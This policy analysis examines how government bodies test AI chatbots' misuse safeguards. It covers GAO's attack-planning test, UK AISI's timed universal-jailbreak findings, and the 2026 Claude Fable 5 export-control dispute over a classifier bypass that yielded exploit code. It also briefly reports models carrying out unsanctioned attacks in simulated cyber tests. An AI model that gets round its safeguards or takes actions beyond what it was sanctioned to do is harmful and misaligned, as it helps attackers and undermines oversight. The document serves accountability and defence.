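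The test used older versions of the chatbots and left some of the information unchecked. Investigators worked with the experts to decide which parts they could safely validate, and GAO acknowledged that safety and time prevented it from verifying every step, according to Brinsa. GAO was right not to test the dangerous steps, but one wrong step can ruin a plan, and the steps too dangerous to test may also be the hardest to carry out. The experts judged the information viable, which is better evidence than a legislator's impression of a fluent answer but doesn't prove that the information would work in practice.

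The investigators posed as people with limited knowledge of AI, but they had read the research on how models fail and could improvise when the prepared prompts did not work, so the 12 hours is not an estimate of how long an ordinary person would need. A real beginner might take longer or give up, while an experienced attacker might be faster.

The largest gap in the evidence is what a user could have found without AI. GAO states that the information "wasn't new" and that the platforms helped by assembling it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The figure of hours comes from the test, but GAO's summary of its methods does not describe a group that attempted the same task without a chatbot, so the figure of weeks or months appears to be an estimate.

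The estimate is plausible, because finding public facts is often easier than choosing among them and putting them in order. The argument that the chatbots made an attack easier depends mostly on this estimate. GAO could have tested it by giving a second team the same scenarios and time limit but only a search engine. GAO's claim would be much stronger if that team had nothing usable after 24 hours, but if it also finished within 12, the chatbots would have added little.

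Reports of real misuse cannot replace that comparison. ABC News notes that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, and that a leading AI company reported in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. These cases confirm that violent people use chatbots, but not whether the gunmen would have managed without one. The users in Yemen evidently needed more help than the model gave them.

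### Hassan's planned hearings

Hassan will have more power to press the companies in January 2027, when the new Congress begins and she is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee. She has said that one of her first hearings will cover AI risks and ways to improve safety. She told reporters, "We need to act now," and warned that if Congress does nothing, somebody will eventually use AI to plan and carry out a major attack, Mascaro reports. GAO's test supports her concern that the information is available, but it did not measure how many people want to use it or could succeed.

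As chair, Hassan will be able to schedule the witnesses herself, and her committee can subpoena documents. She could ask Anthropic what it would need to verify the findings, and OpenAI whether its three poor answers included the information that GAO judged viable. She could also ask all four companies to show that their improvements work against someone who adapts to the chatbot's answers. GAO could repeat its test on the current versions. Even if testing each product now took the full 24 working hours, one team could finish the conversations in 12 eight-hour days, although the expert checks would take longer.

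## Government testing before release

GAO's investigators had to attack finished products from ordinary accounts. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, and UK AISI, its British counterpart, can start testing a model before its release, with help from its developer. They can find flaws that a covert tester would probably miss, and the developer can fix them before launch. But both bodies depend on the developer for most of what they see.

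### The agreements

Neither body can require a developer to hand over a model, so testing starts with an agreement. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its parent agency, NIST, said the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The two governments had agreed that April to test models jointly and share access to them. UK AISI lists two joint pre-release tests from later that year, one of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1.

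MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These allow tests after release as well as before, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day, and its summary of the partnership explicitly includes safeguard testing. The descriptions of CAISI's new agreements refer more broadly to capabilities and security, so a company that has signed with CAISI may not have had its safeguards tested.

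### Three months of attack and repair

The most detailed public account of a government safeguard test is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In May 2025 UK AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. The testers, who included specialists in biosecurity and in attacking AI models, searched prototypes of the safeguards for universal jailbreaks. They reported their findings to OpenAI, which strengthened the safeguards for another round of attacks. The two teams met about once a week until ChatGPT Agent came out in July and GPT-5 in August.

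The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. To fix the flaws, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies and trained its classifiers further. Some flaws were in the product's configuration, which let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. A tester who examined only the classifier would have missed these flaws, because the material never reached it.

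By the end of testing, according to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the system had become substantially stronger. Universal jailbreaks that evaded all of its safeguards now required sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI infers that a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. This holds if bans come quickly enough. For example, if each attempt carried a 2% chance of a ban, someone who needed 200 attempts would have about a 2% chance (0.98^200) of completing them on one account. But OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, so the exercise did not measure how soon a ban would come. A determined attacker could also open more accounts.

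Nearly all of this detail comes from the company. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but refers readers to the companies' own posts for the findings.

A retest can go wrong even when both the developer and the tester want it. UK AISI tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 before its launch in April 2026 and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. According to OpenAI's system card, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify that the final set-up worked because the version it was given had a configuration problem. OpenAI also reported that the final set-up blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from separate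 campaigns by outside testers, which is some reassurance but does not replace the missing retest.

As with GAO's test, rerunning old attacks is not enough. OpenAI says it tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, against jailbreaks from earlier testing and also ran new automated attacks. Officials should ask for both sets of results.

### What access changes

The access that OpenAI gave UK AISI in 2025 went far beyond what a member of the public gets, or what GAO's investigators had.

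| What the tester needs | With the public product | With UK AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| To learn why a request failed | Sees a refusal or a block | Can read the safety monitor's written reasoning |
| To find the layer that stopped it | Has to guess | Can have layers switched off separately |
| To see what the model would say without refusals | Has to get past them first | Has a version with certain guardrails removed |
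| To know where the company draws the line | Has the published rules | Has the internal policy guidance |
| To keep trying | Risks a ban | Has bans switched off |
| To find flaws before launch | Cannot | Can test prototypes |

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 shows how familiarity with a system can help testers. Its team had early access to learn how the product was built, and later attacked the released version. The team found two security flaws that at first looked useless because other protections blocked them. It got past those protections about half the time by combining the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself. A sophisticated attacker could then have controlled the computer systems open to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

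That test concerned outsiders hijacking a user's agent, so it is not evidence about refusals when users ask for help with an attack. But a tester who had dismissed the two flaws separately would have reported that the product was secure. Burges Salmon, a law firm that summarised the 2025 collaborations, says that early access, live signals from the classifiers and sustained contact led to more sophisticated discoveries and faster repairs.

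Access also affects how officials should interpret the result. If testers with all these advantages fail, an equally skilled attacker without them will probably fail too. The public may still be fairly safe if the testers succeed, and OpenAI says that some of what UK AISI found would have been much harder for a malicious user to find. When testers use an ordinary account, a success is more informative than a failure, because anyone else could open the same account. GAO's four successes were therefore alarming even though its investigators had none of UK AISI's tools.

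### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The 40-fold rise in jailbreaking time that UK AISI reported in December 2025 applies only to biological misuse. The 2026 results in the table are for cyber misuse.

| Published | System | Type of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Earlier of the two models | Biological | About 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | Later of the two models | Biological | About 7 hours |
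| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Hours, for some of those found |

The times in the first two rows are from Davies. Even seven hours is less than one expert's working day.

The table does not show that progress stopped in 2026. Cyber safeguards may be harder to build because defenders need help with many of the same tasks as attackers, so a company cannot simply block the whole subject. The testers are also learning, and if they get faster at breaking safeguards, a stronger system can take them the same six hours as a weaker one did. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert hours will become a less useful measure if attackers can leave most of the work to software.

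The GPT-5.6 result is the most worrying. According to a summary of the system card on the blog of Penligent, a security company, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. The jailbreaks worked in long hacking tasks and did not appear to make the model any worse at them. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

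In the same system card, OpenAI wrote that its safeguard testing had been more intensive than for any earlier release. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks had used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. This figure measures the effort put into the search and doesn't show how well the safeguards held up, though a legislator who heard only the figure would probably have been impressed.

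UK AISI attributes the large differences between systems' safeguards mostly to how much effort and money each company puts into them, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The state of the technology alone therefore doesn't explain why one company's safeguards fail much sooner than its competitors'.

### The executive order of June 2026

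Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, requires much more of agencies than of developers. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up the classified cyber tests and the voluntary framework. Developers can give the government early access to a model, ask whether a model under development is advanced enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and help choose the "trusted partners" who get access next.

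Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes the early access as a period of up to 30 days before public release. Under the order, however, the period is up to 30 days before release to the trusted partners, so public release could come more than 30 days after the government gets access. The order also sets no minimum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still comply.

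The order does not mention safeguards. Its benchmark covers cyber abilities, which are only part of what officials need to know. Before GPT-5.5's launch, for instance, UK AISI found that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, a job that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. This suggests how much an attacker could gain from a jailbreak, but not how hard it would be to find one. The order also does not name CAISI, requiring only that the agencies consult its parent body, NIST. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the new assessments may build on CAISI's existing ones.

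Much of the rest of the order concerns defence against hackers. It creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate their repair. It also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. These measures could reduce the damage when a safeguard fails, so they are useful whether or not a company's assurances are true.

The administration finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in mid-October, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia had reviewed a draft in Washington on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reports that the public does not know which models are covered, where the thresholds lie or who the trusted partners are. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank,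 objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right has called for publication, and adds that the preview largely left out open-source developers.

Critics also doubt that the system is voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, bases this argument on events in the weeks after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, which Sam Altman called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and the model came out the next day.

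Conner is right that a company that has just seen a competitor's product leave the market will find it hard to refuse a request. But two cases don't establish how the government will treat every developer, and the order disclaims any power to license. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but he wants Congress to write the rules, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

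The public could not learn from the government's approval of GPT-5.6 what officials had tested or found. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, so approval did not mean that the safeguards had withstood expert attack.

### Dependence on developers and the case for secrecy

A developer can refuse government testing, as Anthropic reportedly did in Britain in September 2026, and British ministers have no power to require it. Conner asks whether the unpublished American framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose access even to the models of companies that want its help.

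Companies also have a new and legitimate reason to be cautious about giving testers access. UK AISI's cyber tests involved 19 unsanctioned actions, two of which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said afterward that it would bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to make such tests safer. UK AISI has since tightened its security, and said in October that work remained. A developer could cite safety when it limits a tester's access, even if its real motive was to avoid scrutiny.

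Time is another constraint. UK AISI and OpenAI worked together for about three months in 2025. At that pace, the order's 30-day maximum would allow only about four weekly meetings, and the developer would have to fit its repairs between them. OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaboration can achieve more than one-off pre-launch tests.

Testers who rely on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to embarrass it. There is some evidence that UK AISI does not. On 28 September it published its finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But dependence can also influence a test less obviously. OpenAI supplied the malicious requests for the GPT-5.5 test, and a developer that chooses the requests can leave out subjects where its safeguards are weak, even by accident. Testers can reduce this risk by adding their own requests.

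The case for keeping some results confidential is strong. A jailbreak can stay dangerous after the developer has blocked it, because attackers may adapt it to other products. Companies would also share fewer prototypes and internal rules if they expected competitors to read about them. The executive order therefore provides for confidentiality and the protection of developers' intellectual property.

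These reasons justify withholding the method of attack, but not every fact about the test. Computer security researchers commonly report a flaw privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. OpenAI treated the ChatGPT Agent flaws similarly, fixing them in July 2025 and describing them in general terms that September. Its GPT-5.5 system card disclosed in a short paragraph who had tested the safeguards, how long the attack took, how widely it worked and that the retest was inconclusive. None of this would help an attacker much. Other developers could publish the same kinds of facts, and the testing bodies could publish them directly so that the public did not have to rely on the company's summary.

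### What "tested by the government" tells a legislator

When a company reports that a government body tested its model, a legislator can conclude only that officials had access to some version of it, not that they tested its safeguards. Both CAISI and UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 before launch, but OpenAI describes CAISI's work as tests of cyber and biological capabilities. When the launch version refused a cyber request, CAISI's testers used a version with reduced refusals, so a committee should not count their work as a second government test of the safeguards.

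Safeguards that have been tested have not necessarily passed. A legislator should ask which body tested them, on which version, with what access and for how long. The most important question is whether the same body then confirmed the repairs on the version that customers use. The body that tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards did not confirm the repairs on that version.

OpenAI wants the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI, because no state could fully match its expertise, resources and access. If Congress agrees, it could require any developer that cites a government test in its assurances to let the testers publish their own answers to these questions.

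## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

Officials who doubt a developer's assurance rarely do more than ask questions. But in June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department issued an order that led the company to take the model offline worldwide. The government and Anthropic settled by the end of the month, but they never publicly agreed on how serious the safeguard failure had been. Hardly anyone else had seen the evidence.

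### What Anthropic claimed at launch

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, went to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defenders of important software. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers meant to stop customers from using the same hacking skills. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called Fable 5 a model it had "made safe for general use".

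In a test based on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 wrote a complete working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that answers when Fable 5's classifiers block a request, did so in 8.8%. Anthropic therefore concluded in the system card that Fable 5 gave users no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 did, but this holds only when the classifiers recognise the request.

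In Anthropic's own tests on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in attacking part of the Chrome browser, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. An outside partner, which Anthropic did not name, found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single harmful requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But ExploitBench does not test attempts to evade the classifiers, and a developer can prepare for techniques that are already public.

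UK AISI's red team was running a harder test and had not finished when Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement that the institute "has made progress towards" a universal jailbreak after a short period of testing. In findings that Anthropic printed in the system card, the institute added that its testers were modifying their attack and that the modified version might work on complete hacking tasks.

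Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this. However, its 12 June statement said no tester had found a universal jailbreak and left out UK AISI's progress towards one. Officials who read only the later statement would have thought the safeguards had held up better than they had.

### Amazon's finding reaches the White House

Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. It also sells its own AI models. Soon after the launch, Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

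Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon cited by Fortune (2026). They said Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call already scheduled on another subject. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a meeting between Jassy and officials including the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The officials decided to block access, and President Trump approved the decision soon afterwards.

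The reports differ on how alarmed Amazon was. According to Fortune, Jassy mentioned the matter in passing, while Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes an "urgent report" that set off a scramble. In its only on-record statement, Amazon says that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Amazon does not say whether its researchers thought their finding justified withdrawing the model.

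### The directive of 12 June

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. The Bloomberg report *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) says that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone and kept its other models available.

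According to Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*, Lutnick relied on government powers to control exports of technology that a foreign military or spy agency might use. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented because officials normally control transfers of sensitive technology, whereas Lutnick was restricting the mere use of a model.

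The order did not fit the reported problem very well. It would have let Americans keep using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to identify them, but a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose cyber safeguards Anthropic had lifted for its partners.

Concern about China might explain the White House's action. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) cites a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That motive would fit the legal power Lutnick used. But Semafor's source was anonymous, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak.

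Officials had been worried about who could use Mythos before the launch. Duncan reports that they had considered export controls because Anthropic had given access to a South Korean telecommunications company, but held off when Anthropic revoked it. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic cites this as proof that the company would act without the threat of controls. An official could as easily conclude that Anthropic had given access to the wrong customer.

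### The officials' case

David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers who had previously run the administration's AI policy, made the fullest public case for the order. He wrote on X on 13 June that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way to bypass the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. He said the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic fixed the flaw.

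Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. He said the company had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, yet called a bypass that opened up the same abilities a minor matter. This is a strong point if the bypass did open up those abilities. But Sacks said his account was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so even the officials' best-known witness was speaking second-hand.

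Most of the other criticism was anonymous. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said Anthropic had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough, and a source familiar with the calls said the company had dismissed the government's first concerns. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position had been "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue".

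Fox Business also reports that administration officials alleged that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up Mythos's full cyber abilities. If six companies had each done so, the problem would be far worse than a single narrow jailbreak. The article does not name the other five, and Anthropic understood that only one potential jailbreak had been shared with the government.

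Several sources told Fox Business that officials had warned Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of Trump's June executive order on AI. Anthropic might therefore reasonably have expected closer attention. But Trump had signed the order only a week before the launch, and his agencies had not yet set up the testing framework it called for, so the two sides had no agreed procedure to follow.

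The officials' best argument is that they did not need to be certain the safeguards had failed. If they had, a model that can write working exploits for most of a set of browser flaws could do a lot of damage in a few days. A suspension while experts checked would have been a defensible precaution, provided the check was quick and the government explained its decision afterwards.

### Anthropic's case

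Anthropic replied on 12 June that the finding was too small to justify a recall. It said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It added that a standard of removing models from the market for narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. The company said it supported a government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

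An unnamed source close to Anthropic also defended the company's conduct, telling Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The same article gives conflicting accounts of whether Amodei could be reached that Friday. An official said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat, while a source close to the company denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

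Both sides may have been describing the same calls. If Anthropic had only 90 minutes, it could not have trained and tested a new classifier, so its only real choice was whether to withdraw the model. It could have declined to withdraw the model while remaining willing to work on a repair, and an official could fairly have reported that it "refused". Dated notes from the calls would show who asked for what.

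Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. In the same statement, though, the company said it had reviewed a written report that it believed was the basis of the order. The government should still have given its own reasons, but Anthropic had information about Amazon's technique when it made its case.

The company released more detailed evidence on 30 June. It had tested whether other models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and it said that many less capable ones could, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. The 12 June statement had not mentioned that Fable 5 had produced exploit code.

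These results are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave an attacker nothing new. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique could have done, because a task that every model can complete doesn't show which models are stronger. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but the results it described all concern the flaws listed in Amazon's report.

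The Firefox test would have been more informative. In 20 attempts at those tasks with Fable 5, testers using Amazon's technique could have expected about 18 working exploits if it unlocked all of Mythos 5's capabilities, and about two if it gave them no more capability than Opus 4.8. A result between those numbers would have suggested a partial failure. CAISI or UK AISI could have run such a test without making the technique public.

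### An outside expert reads the paper

Before the order, Anthropic privately asked Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, to review Amazon's paper. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper.

Moussouris reported that Amazon's researchers had given Fable 5, Mythos and Opus both open-source software with publicly recorded vulnerabilities and new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused one request but complied with another that she considers ordinary defensive work. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing repairs. She concluded that this was not a bypass and should never have led to export controls.

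Her description supports Anthropic's claim that the finding was narrow. Planting flaws is a sensible way to test whether a model can find them, because the researchers know the right answers. But finding a planted flaw is not the same as finding an unknown one in well-protected software. The manual steps also suggest that an attacker would have needed some skill.

The claim that there was no bypass at all is harder to accept, because Fable 5 first declined to help and then gave much the same kind of help, and Anthropic itself later called the behaviour a "reported bypass". The finding can be both a real safeguard failure and a minor one. Another Fortune article (2026) reflects both points, reporting that Moussouris found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk that attackers would use it.

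Moussouris knows the subject well. She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and she spent years helping to renegotiate an international agreement whose 2013 rules on "intrusion software" had accidentally covered much defensive security work. But that experience also gave her a reason to oppose broad controls before she read the paper, and Anthropic had chosen her as its reviewer. Her reading would have been much more convincing if two or three other experts, including one chosen by the government, had reached the same conclusion.

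*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected to the ban. Moussouris signed an open letter with colleagues who, she acknowledged, had not read Amazon's paper. The letter is good evidence that defenders valued the models, but its signatories could not judge how serious the jailbreak was.

Moussouris also argued that nobody could block the behaviour without making the model worse at fixing software. Anthropic's eventual repair tested that prediction.

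### Twelve questions from the House

Some members of Congress condemned the order and others wanted more information first, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*. By 18 June, nearly a week after the shutdown, the government had given no official explanation, Duncan reports.

That day two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions and asked for answers by 26 June. Liccardo's office published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members offered to hold a classified session if necessary, so the department could not easily cite secrecy as a reason not to answer.

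The members asked for an explanation of the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the decision, and for the names of the agencies, contractors or outside evaluators who had prepared them. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had judged every model by the same standard. If the department had tested only Fable 5, it could not have known whether the order removed a capability from the market or only one company's version of it.

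They also asked when officials first raised their concerns, whether those officials had asked Anthropic to pause or fix the model voluntarily, and how long they waited before issuing the order. The answers would do more than anonymous quotations to settle whether Anthropic "refused."

The members also raised legal questions. They understood the order to be an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for something the published rules would otherwise allow. They asked what facts supported any finding that the models posed an unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence. They also asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the law requires before officials label something an emerging technology and control it.

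### The partial release and the settlement

On 26 June, the deadline the members had set, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". He wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Wingrove and Metz report that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. People familiar with the talks told them anonymously that the government had promised to lift the restrictions once it had dealt with its security concerns.

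The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That makes sense if officials trusted the small group of approved users more than they trusted Fable 5's classifiers. It also suggests that they still doubted Anthropic's assurance at launch that its safeguards made the model fit for general sale.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to customers on 1 July and that Lutnick confirmed the change on X. The technical part of the settlement was the new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

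Moussouris had been partly right. Anthropic could block the behaviour, but doing so also interrupted legitimate programmers' work. At launch, the company had said Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Its June announcement gave no updated figure, so a legislator could see how well the repair stopped Amazon's technique but not how much ordinary work it interrupted.

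After the repair, blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit demonstration. The repair therefore improved security only if the technique might also have worked on harder, more dangerous tasks. Otherwise, it mostly changed which model did the work. The published comparisons do not show whether the technique would have worked on such tasks.

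Anthropic made four broader commitments:

- It will give government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with staff to help them test both before a broad release.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government and share new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government tests.
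- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The promise to share safeguards is the most useful of these commitments, because the government's testers often get versions of models with reduced safeguards. But as published, the commitments let Anthropic decide what counts as a "significant" jailbreak and how soon is "quickly", and they give no figure for the computing power.

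Anthropic's commitments have more force than an ordinary company promise. Lutnick's letter of 30 June cited commitments to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving the models, and agree release procedures with the government for current and future models. Baran reports that the department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement for selling the model abroad if Anthropic failed to meet them. It could also do so if "circumstances change", so the requirement could return even if Anthropic kept every commitment.

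### Who could check the evidence

Much of what the public knows about the dispute comes from anonymous sources. Other claims have a named source but depend on evidence that outsiders could not see.

| Claim | Source | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Jassy raised the jailbreak on a scheduled White House call | Two unnamed sources, in Fortune | An on-record account from Amazon or the White House |
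| Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Sacks, second-hand, and unnamed officials | Notes from the calls |
| Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes and no details | An unnamed source close to Anthropic, in Fox Business | Notes from the calls |
| Five companies besides Amazon found a workaround | Unnamed officials, in Fox Business | The companies' reports |
| A China-linked group may have reached Mythos | An unnamed source, in a Semafor report | Access records |
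| Other models could do the same as Fable 5 | Anthropic | A rerun of Amazon's tests by an independent body |
| CAISI considers the safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic | CAISI's own assessment |

In the last claim in the table, Anthropic wrote on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The public has only Anthropic's account of this verdict, which doesn't give the number of attempts, the time CAISI spent, the standard it used or the date it reached its view. The date is especially important because the verdict also covers the safeguards that were in place when the government ordered the restrictions. If CAISI had reached its view before 12 June, the Commerce Department overrode or ignored its own testers. If CAISI reached it afterwards, the testing may have helped persuade the department to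 back down.

A strong set of safeguards can have one weak spot, so CAISI's reported verdict is compatible with Amazon's finding. It is harder to reconcile with the officials' claim that a workaround had opened up all of Mythos's cyber abilities. Either that claim was exaggerated, or CAISI used "strong" in a sense that allowed for a very serious failure.

Records of the conversations could help answer this. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services, and then deletes it in almost all cases. It should therefore have been able to examine Amazon's sessions throughout the dispute. Records from the four days between launch and shutdown would have been due for deletion by 12 July, so anyone investigating later depends on copies that Anthropic, Amazon or the government chose to keep.

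Both sides also had reasons to present the evidence in their own favour. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion, and a serious flaw in its newest product could have frightened investors. The administration had imposed a drastic and legally novel restriction, and admitting that the danger was small would have embarrassed it. It was already fighting Anthropic over the military's use of the company's models, though Sacks insisted that this had nothing to do with the order.

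The public evidence favors Anthropic in the argument about Amazon's finding. Anthropic published comparisons that another laboratory could repeat if it had the report, and the one outside expert known to have read the report broadly agreed with Anthropic. The government published no technical evidence for its more alarming claims. It may have had some, particularly about China, but legislators without access to classified information could not know whether it did.

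### Testimony in July and proposals for next time

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, answered questions about the order at a House budget hearing. S&P Global (2026) reports that Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him whether Jassy had raised concerns with the White House before Lutnick sent the letter. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

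When members pressed Kessler on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was CAISI's job. He did not say what CAISI had found. His answer made it more important for Congress to see CAISI's assessment, because the department was relying on the same body that, according to Anthropic, considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Kessler confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order. He said that "is informed" letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. That explains why the department could act within a day of the call Fortune describes. But the House members had asked about the separate process for controlling an emerging technology, and his answer about licence applications doesn't settle whether that process applied.

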